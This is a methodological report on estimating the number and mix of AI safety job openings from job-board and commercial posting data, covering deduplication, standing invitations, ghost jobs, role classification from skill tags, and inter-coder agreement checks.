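Nineteen days isn't unusually short, though. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025), a paper on American job-posting data, collects earlier estimates: a mean of 14 to 25 days for American vacancies in 2001–2009, 17 to 18 days for British postings and 30.5 days for Austrian ones. Those are means, and the mean for post-training jobs is probably well above 19 days, because a few long-lasting postings would raise it. Since many British postings close about as quickly, 19 days isn't enough to show that employers already had someone in mind.

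A posting may also close quickly for other reasons. Many employers set an initial window of 30, 60 or 90 days, according to *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, and some presumably choose a shorter one. An employer that receives 500 applications in two weeks may close the posting and spend the next two months interviewing people it doesn't already know. Censoring could also make the figure for post-training too low if most of those jobs are recent.

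In a field where the experienced people know one another, employers may well be in contact with the person they hire before they advertise the job. Feeds record only that a posting disappeared, so someone would have to ask employers whether this happened.

### What commercial datasets add

Several companies sell posting data on a larger scale than any volunteer project could collect. LinkUp says it has collected postings from employers' own websites since 2007 and now covers more than 80,000 employers, with daily updates that record both new and removed postings. It uses the method described above and has an archive, so it could in principle provide the missing years from 2019. A buyer would first need to check that it covers small employers such as METR and Apollo Research.

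TheirStack, which sells job listings, does not track when they expire because revisiting each page would raise its costs. Its data can show how many new jobs are posted over time, but estimating how many are open at once requires an assumption about how long listings stay open.

Lightcast, the labour-market data company, covers more kinds of site. Its *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* describes collecting postings from over 220,000 current and past sources, including job boards as well as employers. But Lightcast treats an advertisement as expired after at most 60 days, and a posting made up of several advertisements after at most 121. A job that stays on one careers page for six months will therefore seem to last no more than two months. Hannay's figures suggest that such jobs are common, so the stock of openings calculated from Lightcast's data could be much too low.

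Lightcast's "active postings" also differ from the stock on a given day because they include every posting live at any point in the month. If 160 postings were live at the start of a month and 105 new ones appeared during it, the active total would be 265.

Lightcast relabels its whole archive every month using its latest categories. When it introduced a skill called "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, it could find that skill in postings from earlier years. A series from a single download therefore uses the same definitions throughout, unlike the 80,000 Hours series. But the same search may give different results a year later.

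Commercial data also cover AI hiring in general. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Donaldson, 2026), a study for the UK government based on Lightcast data, found that British postings for the most technical AI jobs fell by 47% in 2023. American postings for AI developers also fell that year, but AI listings on the 80,000 Hours board rose throughout it. A general boom in AI hiring is therefore unlikely to explain the rise. Safety employers may have had separate funding, or the board's staff may have searched harder for openings.

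### Finding a small field among millions of postings

Finding relevant jobs in a dataset that covers the whole economy requires a search, and the choice of search can determine the count. Donaldson ran three searches of British postings from 2021 to 2023. The narrowest, for jobs that require deep technical knowledge of AI, returned 54,805 postings. A broader technical search returned 118,017, and one that also included jobs that only involve using AI tools returned 448,484.

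Keywords for AI governance, a field close to AI safety, have the same problem. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) examined 1,143 American privacy job postings and found AI-related language in 51% of them. This language appeared across compliance, legal and governance work rather than in a separate occupation. A keyword search would return hundreds of privacy jobs in which AI is one duty among many.

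Job postings sometimes mention AI for reasons unrelated to the job. Since the start of 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 staff to disclose in their postings whether they use AI to screen applicants. The share of Ontario job descriptions with AI-related terms rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. Counting those mentions as demand for AI skills would make that demand appear to have tripled.

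Narrow searches find few jobs. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022) searched three large job sites every two months for titles such as "AI ethicist" and "Responsible AI lead", and found 79 suitable postings. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) found responsible AI terms in only 0.9% of AI-related postings across 22 countries. A search for "AI safety" would also miss jobs like infrastructure engineer at METR if the posting didn't use the phrase.

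The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown think tank, has tried to avoid relying on keywords by using a text classifier, a program that classifies postings by their text. CSET wanted to count people who build AI systems. It argues that counting by occupation includes too many people, since only some software engineers work on AI. It says counting by skill does too, since a single AI skill in a long list is enough to qualify a job.

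In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) describe how they built the classifier for CSET. Experts labelled 1,023 postings by hand, judging whether each job required technical AI knowledge and contributed directly to developing AI systems. The researchers then wrote more than 60 rough labelling rules. Some searched for phrases such as "build machine learning pipelines", and others used a language model to answer a question about the posting. Software combined the rules' results into labels for 50,000 postings, which the researchers used to train the classifier.

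It found 331,445 AI development postings in the United States in 2025, about 0.8% of all postings that year. For January 2010 to February 2026, it found 1.6 million, whereas CSET's earlier occupation-based method gave 80 million for the same data.

The researchers tested the classifier on 108 postings they had labelled by hand, 45 of which were AI development jobs. It found 43 of the 45 and wrongly accepted seven of the other 63, so 86% of the 50 postings it accepted were AI development jobs. The counts here follow from the published percentages; the brief's results table seems to have swapped the sizes of the two groups.

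That result doesn't apply to the full dataset. American employers published about 41 million postings in 2025. If the classifier had wrongly accepted one in nine of them, as it did in the test, it would have returned more than four million false matches, but it returned only 331,445 matches in total. The test postings must have been harder to classify than the average posting, probably because the researchers had deliberately added postings that mention AI. The share of the 331,445 matches that are AI development jobs is unknown.

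AI safety postings are much harder to pick out because they are so rare. The 80,000 Hours board listed about 1,260 AI jobs worldwide in 2024. Even if all of them had been in the US, they would have made up only about one in 33,000 US postings in a year like 2025. A classifier that wrongly accepted one in 1,000 unrelated postings would return about 41,000 false matches, far outnumbering the real ones. Searching only within CSET's 331,445 postings would reduce the errors but miss most policy and operations jobs, because CSET's classifier is designed to identify technical development work.

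An analyst can avoid most job-by-job sorting by taking a list of safety organizations and extracting every posting under their names from a commercial archive. Only the large companies' postings then need to be sorted individually. The analyst should also check how the archive records each employer's name. Lightcast generally files a subsidiary's postings under its parent unless the subsidiary advertises as a separate brand, so a search for Google DeepMind might find nothing because its jobs are listed among thousands of others under Google.

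## Removing duplicates and listings with no job behind them

A file of listings combined from job boards, employer feeds and a commercial archive contains many duplicates. To count openings, an analyst has to match the listings that belong to the same posting, then work out how many openings, if any, each posting represents.

### Matching records

*Combining Embeddings and Domain Knowledge for Job Posting Duplicate Detection* (2024) warns that matching listings by employer and job title is an unreliable way to find duplicates, because companies publish the same position on different sites with slightly different wording. The paper deals with recruiters who compile lists of freelance IT work.

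Employers' names need standardizing before duplicates are removed. One job site lists a notice from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, under its proper name, while another lists the center's *Expression of Interest* under "Aisafety". METR used to be called ARC Evals, and its *General Expression of Interest* has appeared in its feed under both names. Lightcast's posting counts fell when it improved its recognition of company names, because it could then match duplicates it had missed.

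Titles need similar treatment, so that "Sr. Research Engineer (London)" and "Senior Research Engineer" become identical. The word "senior" has to stay, since an employer may want a senior engineer and a junior one at the same time. Copies of a notice can also differ in place and date. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has an *Expression of Interest (Operations)* that one site puts in London. Another site lists what looks like the same notice under London and Amsterdam. One site dates METR's *General Expression of Interest* (2026) to 7 March 2026, while another has shown it as 40 months old.

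After this tidying, a reasonable rule for a small field is:

*Two listings belong to the same posting if they have the same employer, normalized title and place, and the later one appeared while the earlier one was live or within 60 days of its disappearance.*

Lightcast matches on the same three fields, but its 60 days start when the first advertisement appears. Lightcast says that if an employer posted the same advertisement every day for a year, it would count the advertisement six times. Starting the 60 days when the listing disappears avoids this, but requires a record of when each listing was last live.

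The choice of window can change the total noticeably. When Lightcast adopted the 60-day window, its counts for all past dates fell by 15.3% in New Zealand and rose by 2.5% in Great Britain.

The rule will miss copies with reworded titles. Software can suggest likely pairs, but someone has to check them. *On the Task of Job Posting Deduplication* (Thivaios, Zervas and colleagues, 2026) searched 50,000 postings for pairs that appeared within 14 days of each other and had similar employers, titles, places and descriptions. Four-fifths of the postings came from Greek job sites and the rest were synthetic. Recruitment specialists then read all 6,669 pairs. They disagreed at first on about one pair in ten, and judged only 40.4% to be true duplicates. Deleting one posting from every pair would have removed thousands of distinct postings.

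Thivaios and colleagues also tested whether language models could identify duplicates. GPT-4o found 98% of the true duplicates, and 92% of the pairs it labelled as duplicates were correct. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, found every duplicate but labelled three-quarters of all pairs as duplicates. A current model would probably do at least as well as GPT-4o, but an analyst should still check a sample of its labels.

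Automated matching can also miss duplicates. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, Azamnouri et al. (2026) searched their postings in three passes for exact copies, similar wording and similar meaning. The people labelling the postings still found 39 more duplicates, about 4% of the collection. The field's best-known board has around 1,260 AI listings a year, few enough that reading every doubtful pair is feasible.

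Methods designed for whole economies can also merge advertisements for different jobs. Eurostat's *Reference Metadata in Euro SDMX Metadata Structure (ESMS)* (2023) describes three stages of matching: first on web addresses and reference numbers, then on the text and location, and finally on fields such as publication date, occupation, place, skills and industry. The fields named for the last stage don't include the employer, so if two London institutes advertised for similar researchers on the same day, their advertisements could be counted as one. That error would matter far more in a count of 69 than in a count of millions.

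### Two cities, or a second attempt

If an institute publishes identical postings for a research engineer in London and San Francisco, it may want one person in either city or one in each. The rule above keeps the postings separate because the places differ, and Thivaios and colleagues likewise told their models to treat different locations as different jobs. *Prompt Engineer* (2025), a study of the skills that AI employers ask for, instead grouped postings whose texts were at least 95% similar and kept one from each group, noting that international companies publish the same posting in several regions. That makes sense for studying skills, since a repeated advertisement would give its skills extra weight, but it would make a count of openings too low if the institute wanted one person in each city.

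Greenhouse's employer feeds give each post one number and the underlying job another, so two posts with the same job number belong to the same job. But one job can have several openings. Unless the advertisement makes the number clear (as in "based in London or San Francisco"), the analyst should count one opening in a low estimate and two in a high one.

Reposts cause a similar problem. If an employer takes down an advertisement in March and publishes it again in June, the rule treats the June advertisement as a new posting because the gap is longer than 60 days. The employer may have reposted it because nobody suitable applied, the new hire left, or the team now wants a second person. June's stock is right in each case, but the year's flow will be one too high if the employer was still trying to fill the original position.

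A job number that reappears is good evidence that the employer has reopened the old job. Greenhouse's individual job records also include the date of first publication, so they are worth downloading. If neither the job number nor the date shows whether a repost is a new opening, it adds nothing to the low estimate and one opening to the high one.

### One posting for several hires

Duplicates inflate a count of postings, but the count also misses openings when one posting is for several people. According to *Create job*, part of Greenhouse's guide for employers, employers must enter the number of openings for each job, and each opening is for one hire. A job can have up to 200 unfilled openings at once. The sample entries for Greenhouse's public feed have no field for this number, so outsiders usually have to rely on the wording of the advertisement.

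Plural job titles are the best clue that one listing covers several openings. The recruitment post *Apollo Research (AI Safety Evals) is hiring across Evals, Governance and Ops* announced "five roles to start in 2026", the first of which was for research scientists and engineers. Five is probably the number of kinds of job, so Apollo could easily have wanted more than five people.

The analyst who studied 3,654 postings from the 80,000 Hours board noted that some jobs may have appeared more than once and some postings may have covered several hires. The analyst couldn't check how often either happened but thought it unlikely to affect the results much. That is a reasonable guess for the shares of different skills, which were the subject of the study, but it is less safe for the total number of openings because there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

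### Standing invitations

Many AI safety organizations accept applications from people who don't fit any current vacancy. Forethought, a research nonprofit, sets no deadline for its *Expression of interest* and tells applicants that by default they won't get a reply. METR used its form to invite researchers, engineers, communicators and contractors to get in touch while it was unsure of its longer-term hiring plans. In *Expression of Interest*, Apollo Research named operations and governance as areas where it would probably hire later, and said it would check applications only "when the need arises".

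These invitations inflate the count. They are easy to remove from a Greenhouse feed because they have no job number. On a job board, the analyst has to look for phrases such as "general application", which are not always reliable. Apollo's operations notice has "Expression of Interest" in its title, but it also describes the role and specifies at least two years' experience, so Apollo may well have had a position in mind. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Expression of Interest* entry, apparently for the same job, lists it as full-time. I would not delete such a notice because of its title alone.

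The best evidence of how often listings have no job behind them is a hand count from the 80,000 Hours board. *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists?*, a forum post, examined the 40 operations listings in the board's AI safety category in May 2023 (the post gives the day as both the 5th and the 13th). Nine were general applications with no apparent position behind them, and eight were really information security jobs. If no listing was in both groups, only 23 were actual operations jobs. The eight security jobs still belong in the total, but as security work.

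The same post found six expressions of interest among 72 research and engineering listings. Some listings had both labels, so the two groups together contained between nine and 15 expressions of interest, or 8% to 14% of the 110 AI safety and policy roles on the board at the time.

The hand count could be accurate, and the analyst who studied the 3,654 postings could still be right that expressions of interest are rare enough to leave in. The hand count covers listings open at one time, while the file records new postings over time. An invitation to express interest that stays up for a year appears in every snapshot taken that year but only once among the new postings. If 15 of the 110 listings were invitations lasting a year each, and the other 95 lasted nine weeks (the board's average in 2024), invitations would make up less than 3% of new postings, or about 100 of the 3,654. Removing invitations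 therefore matters much more for a snapshot than for an annual total, and it matters most for a snapshot of operations jobs.

### Advertisements the employer does not intend to fill

A ghost job is an advertisement for a position the employer does not currently intend to fill. Ghost jobs inflate the count and are hard to detect from outside. A posting that stays up for months is a possible sign, but Ng (2024) notes in *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* that the employer may be struggling to find good candidates.

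Published rates of fake listings vary partly because some are shares of postings and others are shares of employers. Fortune (2025) reported that 18% to 22% of jobs listed through Greenhouse were fake, and that almost 70% of companies using Greenhouse had posted at least one fake job in the second quarter of 2024. In a 2024 survey by the careers site Resume Builder, 40% of employers admitted to advertising at least one fake job that year. The 40% and 70% are shares of employers, so neither can be used as the fraction of postings to remove from a count.

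Grigera Naón (2026), in *Arizona senator warns ‘ghost jobs’ are warping labor data*, compares 7.6 million American openings in April with 5.1 million hires and concludes that about one in three advertised positions did not lead to a hire. But openings are counted at one point in time and hires over a whole month, so the same figures would result if employers filled every opening after an average of a month and a half.

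Ng estimates that up to 21% of advertisements may be ghost jobs, based on 269,347 interview reviews on Glassdoor. Ng had ChatGPT label 2,000 reviews, then used those labels to train a smaller model to classify the rest. The model flagged 75% of the reviews from people who had a negative experience and 5% of those from people who had a positive one, so it may have been detecting disappointment as much as ghost jobs. A keyword search flagged only 1.3% of reviews, most of them for the word "ghosted", which can simply mean that the employer stopped replying. Ng accepts that some flagged reviews may come from people who lost to a better candidate, but argues that many other applicants never report ghost jobs.

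These rates may not apply to AI safety. In Ng's data, the flagged share was 14.5% for employers with up to 50 staff and 24.8% for those with 1,001 to 5,000, which suggests a lower rate at small nonprofits. But it was about 30% for both charitable foundations and software developers, and 13% for national agencies. AI safety employers include organizations like all of these, and there seems to be no published rate for the field.

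Applying a general rate would also risk removing the same listings twice. Ng counts advertisements that employers keep up to build a pool of candidates. AI safety organizations often do this openly through expressions of interest, which the analyst has already removed. Some supposed ghosts are duplicates. A recruiter quoted by SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, describes them as "just clones representing a real job". Another says managers sometimes pause hiring but want to keep the advertisement up, or advertise because policy requires it when they already have an internal candidate.

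Advertisements for real jobs can also stay online after the jobs are no longer open. *Directed Search with Phantom Vacancies* (2022), an economic model calibrated with US data, finds that these outdated listings contribute heavily to inefficiency in job searches. They are easier to remove than ghost jobs because an analyst can check whether a job board's listing is still in the employer's feed.

### From 100 listings to a range of openings

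The table below is an illustration, not an estimate for any real board. It starts with 100 listings from a snapshot of several boards and assumes 30 are plain copies. The low estimate treats six more as repeats of the same opening in another city or at a later date. Invitations make up 14% of the remaining postings in the low estimate and 8% in the high one, as in the hand count. The low estimate then removes 14.5% as ghost jobs, which is Ng's figure for the smallest employers. The high estimate removes no ghost jobs and assumes one posting in ten is for two people.

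| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw listings | 100 | 100 |
| Remove copies of the same posting | −30 | −30 |
| Merge possible repeats across cities and dates | −6 | 0 |
| Remove standing invitations | −9 | −6 |
| Remove possible ghost jobs | −8 | 0 |
| Add extra hires covered by one posting | 0 | +6 |
| **Openings** | **47** | **70** |

The two estimates differ by 23 openings, and ghost jobs and extra hires account for 14 of them. Narrowing that part of the range would mean asking employers how many people they plan to hire.

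## Sorting postings into research, engineering, policy and operations

After removing duplicates and standing invitations to apply, an analyst can sort the remaining postings into the four types of role. Job titles are the quickest way to do this, but employers use the same title for very different work.

### Titles that mislead

METR has advertised for a research engineer to produce tasks and benchmarks that can determine whether a model is dangerous, which is mostly research. In Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens*, the work includes making a computing cluster more reliable and getting more jobs through it, which is mostly engineering. (The Anthropic job isn't specifically about safety, so many counts would leave it out, but the company's safety teams use the title too.)

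A job title can depend on the applicant as much as on the work. Anthropic tells candidates in *Shape how AI meets the world* that "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering". It advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will do better in the interviews.

*Jobs*, an online list of vacancies from 2025 and 2026, gives each posting one or more skill tags. The tag names are nearly the same as those on the 80,000 Hours board, though it isn't clear whether they come from there. Anthropic's postings for a research scientist and a research engineer in interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, appear in *Jobs* on the same day, and both are tagged "research" and "software engineering".

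Some employers have stopped separating research and engineering roles. An earlier version of Anthropic's recruitment page, *Join the team*, gave all research and engineering hires the title "Member of Technical Staff". METR has merged its applications for research engineers, research scientists and leaders of research streams into a single post, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. A count by title would wrongly suggest that METR stopped seeking research engineers after the merger.

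"Technical staff" may also do work that isn't technical. Sage, a nonprofit, used the title *Member of Technical Staff, AI Digest* for a job that involved building interactive explainers about AI and attracting readers among policymakers and the public. Sage wanted candidates to have at least two of experience with language models, web development skills, and a background in policy or journalism, so a journalist who uses language models heavily could qualify without being a web developer.

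The title "policy researcher" fits both the research and policy categories. CARMA, a research group, advertised for a *Public Security Policy Researcher* to plan for AI-related emergencies and find weak points in critical systems. The think tank IAPS's posting *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager* covers a team leader and one or two researchers who work on international AI policy. Sorting by the word "research" would group all of these jobs with those of scientists who run experiments on models. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a later post by the analyst who studied 3,654 postings from the 80,000 Hours board, warns that writing about hiring needs often leaves "research" undefined. The word usually means technical research but may include legal and policy work.

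The word "policy" is ambiguous because at an AI company it can mean the company's rules for its own models. On *Jobs*, Anthropic's "Policy Manager, Harmful Persuasion" and OpenAI's "Model Policy Manager, Chemical and Biological Risk" both have a strategy tag but no policy tag.

Program managers are usually organizers, but what they organize varies. The Center for AI Safety's *Program Manager* lists fellowships, workshops, publications and policy initiatives. *Jobs* has two entries for a program manager at the center, 11 days apart, with the same location and level of experience. One is tagged strategy, and the other is tagged strategy and operations. They may be separate jobs, but a count of operations tags would include only one.

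The title "chief of staff" covers an even wider range of work. CAIS's *Chief of Staff / Program Operations (Public Engagement)* was to run calendars, workflows and suppliers for one team. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wanted its chief of staff to set goals with the director, manage staff across teams and take part in hiring decisions. GovAI's *DC Chief of Staff* role included shaping strategy in Washington, setting up an office, running recruitment and looking after relationships. GovAI expected the balance of these duties to depend on the person it hired.

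### A rule based on the work

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Classification principles* classify American workers by the work they do. The same idea gives a rule for job postings:

*Put each posting in the family of the work that, judging by the duties the employer describes, will take up most of the person's time. Ignore the job title and the type of employer.*

For this to work, coders also need to agree on where borderline work belongs:

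- Designing and running tests of models counts as research.
- Information security counts as engineering.
- Legal and policy research, efforts to persuade policymakers, and work on companies' own rules for AI count as policy.
- Finance, recruitment, events, fellowships and general communications count as operations.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* distinguishes operations, the "backend of every organisation", from fieldbuilding, which includes organizing fellowships and matching candidates with employers, but notes that the two overlap a lot. Keeping them in one family avoids a distinction that coders would probably draw inconsistently.

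When a job fits two occupations, the Bureau of Labor Statistics chooses the one that requires more skill or, if that doesn't settle it, the one the worker spends more time on. The skill test works poorly for AI safety postings because the people sorting them would have to decide whether research takes more skill than engineering or policy. Many would probably say yes, and they would then put most of the doubtful postings in research.

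A better tie-break is to use the main function if the employer names one, and otherwise the first duty listed. MIT FutureTech mentions applied research, stakeholder engagement and project delivery in its *Senior Researcher* posting, but it also calls the job a "research staff role" and describes its primary function, so the posting counts as research.

The Bureau generally classifies supervisors of professional staff with the people they supervise, but puts people who mainly plan and direct in a separate management group. The four families have no management group, so the simplest solution is to classify team leaders with their teams and to put chiefs of staff and heads of whole organizations in operations.

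| Posting | Main work | Family |
|---|---|---|
| METR, research engineer | Producing tests for dangerous models | Research |
| Sage, member of technical staff | Building explainers and finding readers | Engineering, by tie-break |
| CARMA, policy researcher | Planning for AI emergencies | Policy |
| CAIS, program manager | Running fellowships, workshops and publications | Operations |
| LawAI, chief of staff | Setting goals and managing staff | Operations |
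| GovAI, research manager | Supervising fellows and running their programme | Policy, by tie-break |

The last case, GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, is hard to classify. Its core responsibility is a fellowship programme, which suggests operations, but the first duty is to supervise the research of about 15 fellows and meet each of them weekly. The fellows study AI governance, so the tie-break puts the posting under policy, though two careful people could still disagree.

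Coders should also have an "unclear" category and report how many postings end up in it. For example, CAIS's *Member of Program Staff* posting listed public engagement, operations, publications, special projects and research, with examples ranging from a publicity campaign to helping researchers build tests for deception. Operations is the best guess because CAIS wanted "dynamic operators", but a coder who isn't sure should be able to mark the posting "unclear".

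### What the 80,000 Hours tags contain

Few analysts will have the full text of old postings. The 80,000 Hours records have skill tags instead, and the analyst who obtained the records counted the tags on all 3,654 postings.

| Tag | Postings | Share of all postings |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1,571 | 43% |
| Policy | 890 | 24.4% |
| Software engineering | 758 | 20.7% |
| Operations | 702 | 19.2% |
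| Information security | 683 | 18.7% |
| Management | 512 | 14% |
| Strategy | 298 | 8.2% (12.2% of those after 1 June 2024) |
| Outreach | 253 | 6.9% |
| Other | 176 | 4.8% |
| Data | 83 | 2.3% |
| Legal | 44 | 1.2% |
| Finance | 43 | 1.2% |

The shares add up to about 165% because the 3,654 postings have 6,013 tags between them, or 1.65 each. The most common pairs were:

| Pair of tags | Postings | Share of all postings |
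|---|---|---|
| Research and policy | 414 | 11.3% |
| Research and software engineering | 362 | 9.9% |
| Software engineering and information security | 231 | 6.3% |
| Research and information security | 192 | 5.3% |
| Operations and management | 153 | 4.2% |
| Research and management | 148 | 4% |
| Policy and management | 108 | 3% |
| Strategy and management | 104 | 2.9% |

Nearly half of the policy postings and nearly half of the software engineering postings also have a research tag. Of the 44 legal postings, 27 also have a policy tag, 25 have a research tag and 19 have both.

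The tags describe the main skills a candidate needs, which may not match the main task. A software engineer who builds tools for an experiment may need research skills without being hired to do research. In the board's FAQ, 80,000 Hours explains how staff choose roles but not how they choose tags. It has acknowledged elsewhere that categorizing roles is difficult and that its staff are "surely mistaken about them in some ways", which probably affects the trends. In the hand count of operations listings from 2023, eight of the 40 were really information security jobs, which suggests that such mistakes can affect a large share of the listings under a single tag.

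### Three ways to get from tags to a mix

The simplest method is to count every tag. This gives the number of postings that call for each skill, but the shares add up to more than 100%, so they don't show how the jobs divide.

Another method is to split each posting equally among its tags, so a job tagged research and policy adds half a posting to each. The shares then add up to 100%, but a family with several of a job's tags gets a larger portion of that job.

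The third method is to give each posting one main family, using the rule above. This comes closest to what people usually mean by the mix of jobs. It ignores secondary skills and takes longer, but at two minutes per posting, one person could read all 3,654 in about three working weeks.

The eight full-time AI jobs that *Jobs* dates to 24 February 2026 show how much the choice matters. Five are tagged as research and also as software engineering, information security or both: a team leader at the UK's AI Security Institute, two researchers at OpenAI, a research engineer at Anthropic and a researcher at a security company. The other three are a senior government policy post and two operations jobs. The table ignores management tags because they don't belong to any family. The last row assumes that someone reading the postings would put four of the five technical jobs in research and the Anthropic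 job in engineering.

| Method | Research | Engineering | Policy | Operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count each family that appears | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| Split equally among tags | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| One main family | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Depending on how the postings are counted, engineering ties for first place, leads outright or ties for last. It leads when each posting is split equally among its tags, because two of the five postings have both engineering tags as well as a research tag, so research gets only a third of each. Splitting by family instead would give research and engineering 2.5 postings each.

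The same problem affects the full file. Engineering comes third if software engineering stands alone, behind research and policy. Adding information security moves it to second, but the 231 postings with both tags should count only once:

758 + 683 − 231 = 1,210 postings, or 33%

Counting policy research as policy, as the coding rule requires, makes another large difference. Removing the 414 postings tagged as both research and policy leaves 1,157 in research, or 32%, slightly less than engineering.

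The jobs tagged as both research and engineering still have to be sorted. Of the research postings, 362 also have a software engineering tag and 192 have an information security tag. Some may have both, so the total is between 362 and 554. Counting them all as research, or all as engineering, gives the highest and lowest possible counts for each family.

| Treatment of overlaps | Research | Engineering | Policy | Operations |
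|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every family | 43% | 33% | 24% | 19% |
| Put policy research in policy | 32% | 33% | 24% | 19% |
| Also put technical overlaps in research | 32% | 18–23% | 24% | 19% |
| Or put technical overlaps in engineering | 17–22% | 33% | 24% | 19% |

(Some rows still don't add up to 100%, because other overlaps remain and some postings have none of these tags. The 17–22% would be a little higher if some jobs have research, policy and engineering tags all at once.)

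Research can therefore rank first or fall behind policy with the same postings and tags. An exact split would require reading the postings tagged as both research and engineering. Until someone does that, it's safer to say that research and engineering together make up the largest part of the file than to say which is larger.

The figure for operations also depends on which tags the family includes. Adding finance changes it little, since 27 of the 43 finance postings already have an operations tag. Adding outreach could raise it much more, to about 27% and ahead of policy, if none of the 253 outreach postings had an operations or finance tag. The true increase is probably smaller, because some outreach postings will already have one of those tags and others involve persuading policymakers, which belongs in policy.

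Splitting each posting equally among its tags requires the number of tags on each posting, which is in the original file but not in the published totals. Dividing each tag's total by 6,013 instead would give a job with three tags three times the weight of a job with one.

### When the labels change

The board gave software its own tag in October 2022, so a count of jobs tagged "engineering" since 2019 would show a fall at that point. The file of 3,654 postings starts after the change, but a longer series would have to combine the two later tags or sort the older jobs by hand. *An Analysis of Engineering Jobs on the 80,000 Hours Job Board* notes that even after the split, a few AI safety jobs with the physical engineering tag might fit better under software.

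The other change came in mid-2024, partway through the file. Until then, the operations tag included strategy, so some of the 702 operations postings would now have only a strategy tag. The analyst had Claude, Anthropic's language model, use the later ratio of strategy to operations to estimate how many were operations postings in the current sense. Claude estimated about 554, or 15.2% of all postings, which would put operations behind information security. The analyst considers the estimate unreliable, partly because the ratio may have been different before the change.

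Working backwards gives a rough size for the break. If 298 strategy postings are 12.2% of those after 1 June 2024, about 2,440 postings came after that date and about 1,200 before it. If Claude assumed that the older operations postings would have divided in the same ratio as the later ones, the total of 554 implies about 332 operations postings before the change and 370 after it. In that case 370 ÷ (370 + 298), or 55%, of the 332 older postings were really operations, which is about 184, and 370 + 184 = 554.

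Operations would then make up about 27% of postings before June 2024 and 15% afterwards. A chart of the raw tags would show the share falling by almost half, even if employers had kept advertising the same mix of jobs.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics dealt with a similar break when it changed its occupation codes. Its wage estimates for May 2019 combined four rounds of data under the old codes with two under the new ones, according to the Job Center of Wisconsin. The Bureau used temporary hybrid codes that combined occupations from both systems. The equivalent here is to use a single "operations or strategy" category for all years and count any posting with both tags once. This makes the years more comparable but loses the detail the new tag was meant to add.

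To keep the detail, an analyst can recode a sample under both schemes:

1. Draw a random sample of postings from before the change, some with the operations tag and some without.
2. Have coders apply the current tags without seeing the old ones.
3. Work out what share of the old operations postings keep the tag, and what share of the others gain it.
4. Apply those shares to all the postings from before the change.

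Suppose coders look at 100 of the older operations postings and keep the tag on 75, either alone or with strategy. If no other postings gain the tag, 75% of 332 gives 249 true operations postings before the change. Adding the later 370 gives 619, or 16.9% of the file instead of 15.2%. With a sample of 100, the 16.9% is uncertain by about one percentage point either way. The coders could also recode all 332 if the full texts survive.

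The coders may apply tags more or less readily than the board's staff. Comparing their tags with the staff's on some postings from after the change would show whether part of the difference comes from the coders.

### Testing whether two people agree

A coding rule is useful only if different people apply it the same way. The usual test is to have two coders independently sort the same set of postings, which nobody looked at while writing the rule.

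The percentage of postings on which they agree can be misleading. If both coders put 90% of postings in research and chose which ones at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this invented example with 100 postings, the rows show coder A's choices and the columns show coder B's.

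| | Research | Engineering | Policy | Operations | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 30 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 42 |
| Engineering | 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Policy | 3 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 18 |
| Operations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 15 |
| **Total for B** | **38** | **29** | **20** | **13** | **100** |

The coders agree on 30 + 20 + 14 + 12 = 76 postings. To find the agreement expected by chance, multiply their shares for each family and add the results:

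(0.42 × 0.38) + (0.25 × 0.29) + (0.18 × 0.20) + (0.15 × 0.13) = 0.29

Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.29) ÷ (1 − 0.29), or about 0.66.

The table is more useful than the single number because it shows that 13 of the 24 disagreements are between research and engineering. Combining those two families would raise agreement to 89% and kappa to about 0.78. A sensible next step for an analyst who got this result would be to add examples of research engineers to the instructions and test the revised instructions on new postings. If that didn't help, the analyst could report research and engineering as one technical family.

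Disagreements about individual postings may matter less for the overall mix. Coder A puts 42% of postings in research and coder B 38%, which are close because many of their disagreements cancel out. But if A coded only 2023 and B only 2025, research would appear to shrink even if the mix had not changed, so each coder should code a random selection of postings from every year.

High agreement doesn't prove that the postings were sorted correctly, because two people who ignored the instructions and went by job titles could also have a high kappa.

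### Using a language model as a coder

A language model can read thousands of postings much faster than a person, but its labels need the same test. The analysis of the 3,654 postings used Claude to sort the 540 employers by type, and Claude classified many private companies as NGOs. The analyst called it "quite bad" at the task and used simple rules for most categories instead.

A model might still sort jobs into families well, because a job posting usually describes the work in detail, while an organization's name often gives no clue to its legal status. But the mistakes mostly went in one direction, which distorts a mix far more than scattered mistakes do.

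A reasonable way to check the model is to have two people code about 200 postings and discuss them until they agree. The analyst then compares the model's labels with theirs for each job family, and can use the error rates to correct the totals. Suppose the model labels 30% of all postings as policy. In the test, 80% of the postings it labeled policy belonged there, and so did 5% of those it put elsewhere. The corrected share is (0.30 × 0.80) + (0.70 × 0.05), or 27.5%. This correction works only if the test postings are a random sample of the whole file. If they are unusually hard to classify, as they apparently were in CSET's test of its classifier, the error rates won't apply to the whole file.

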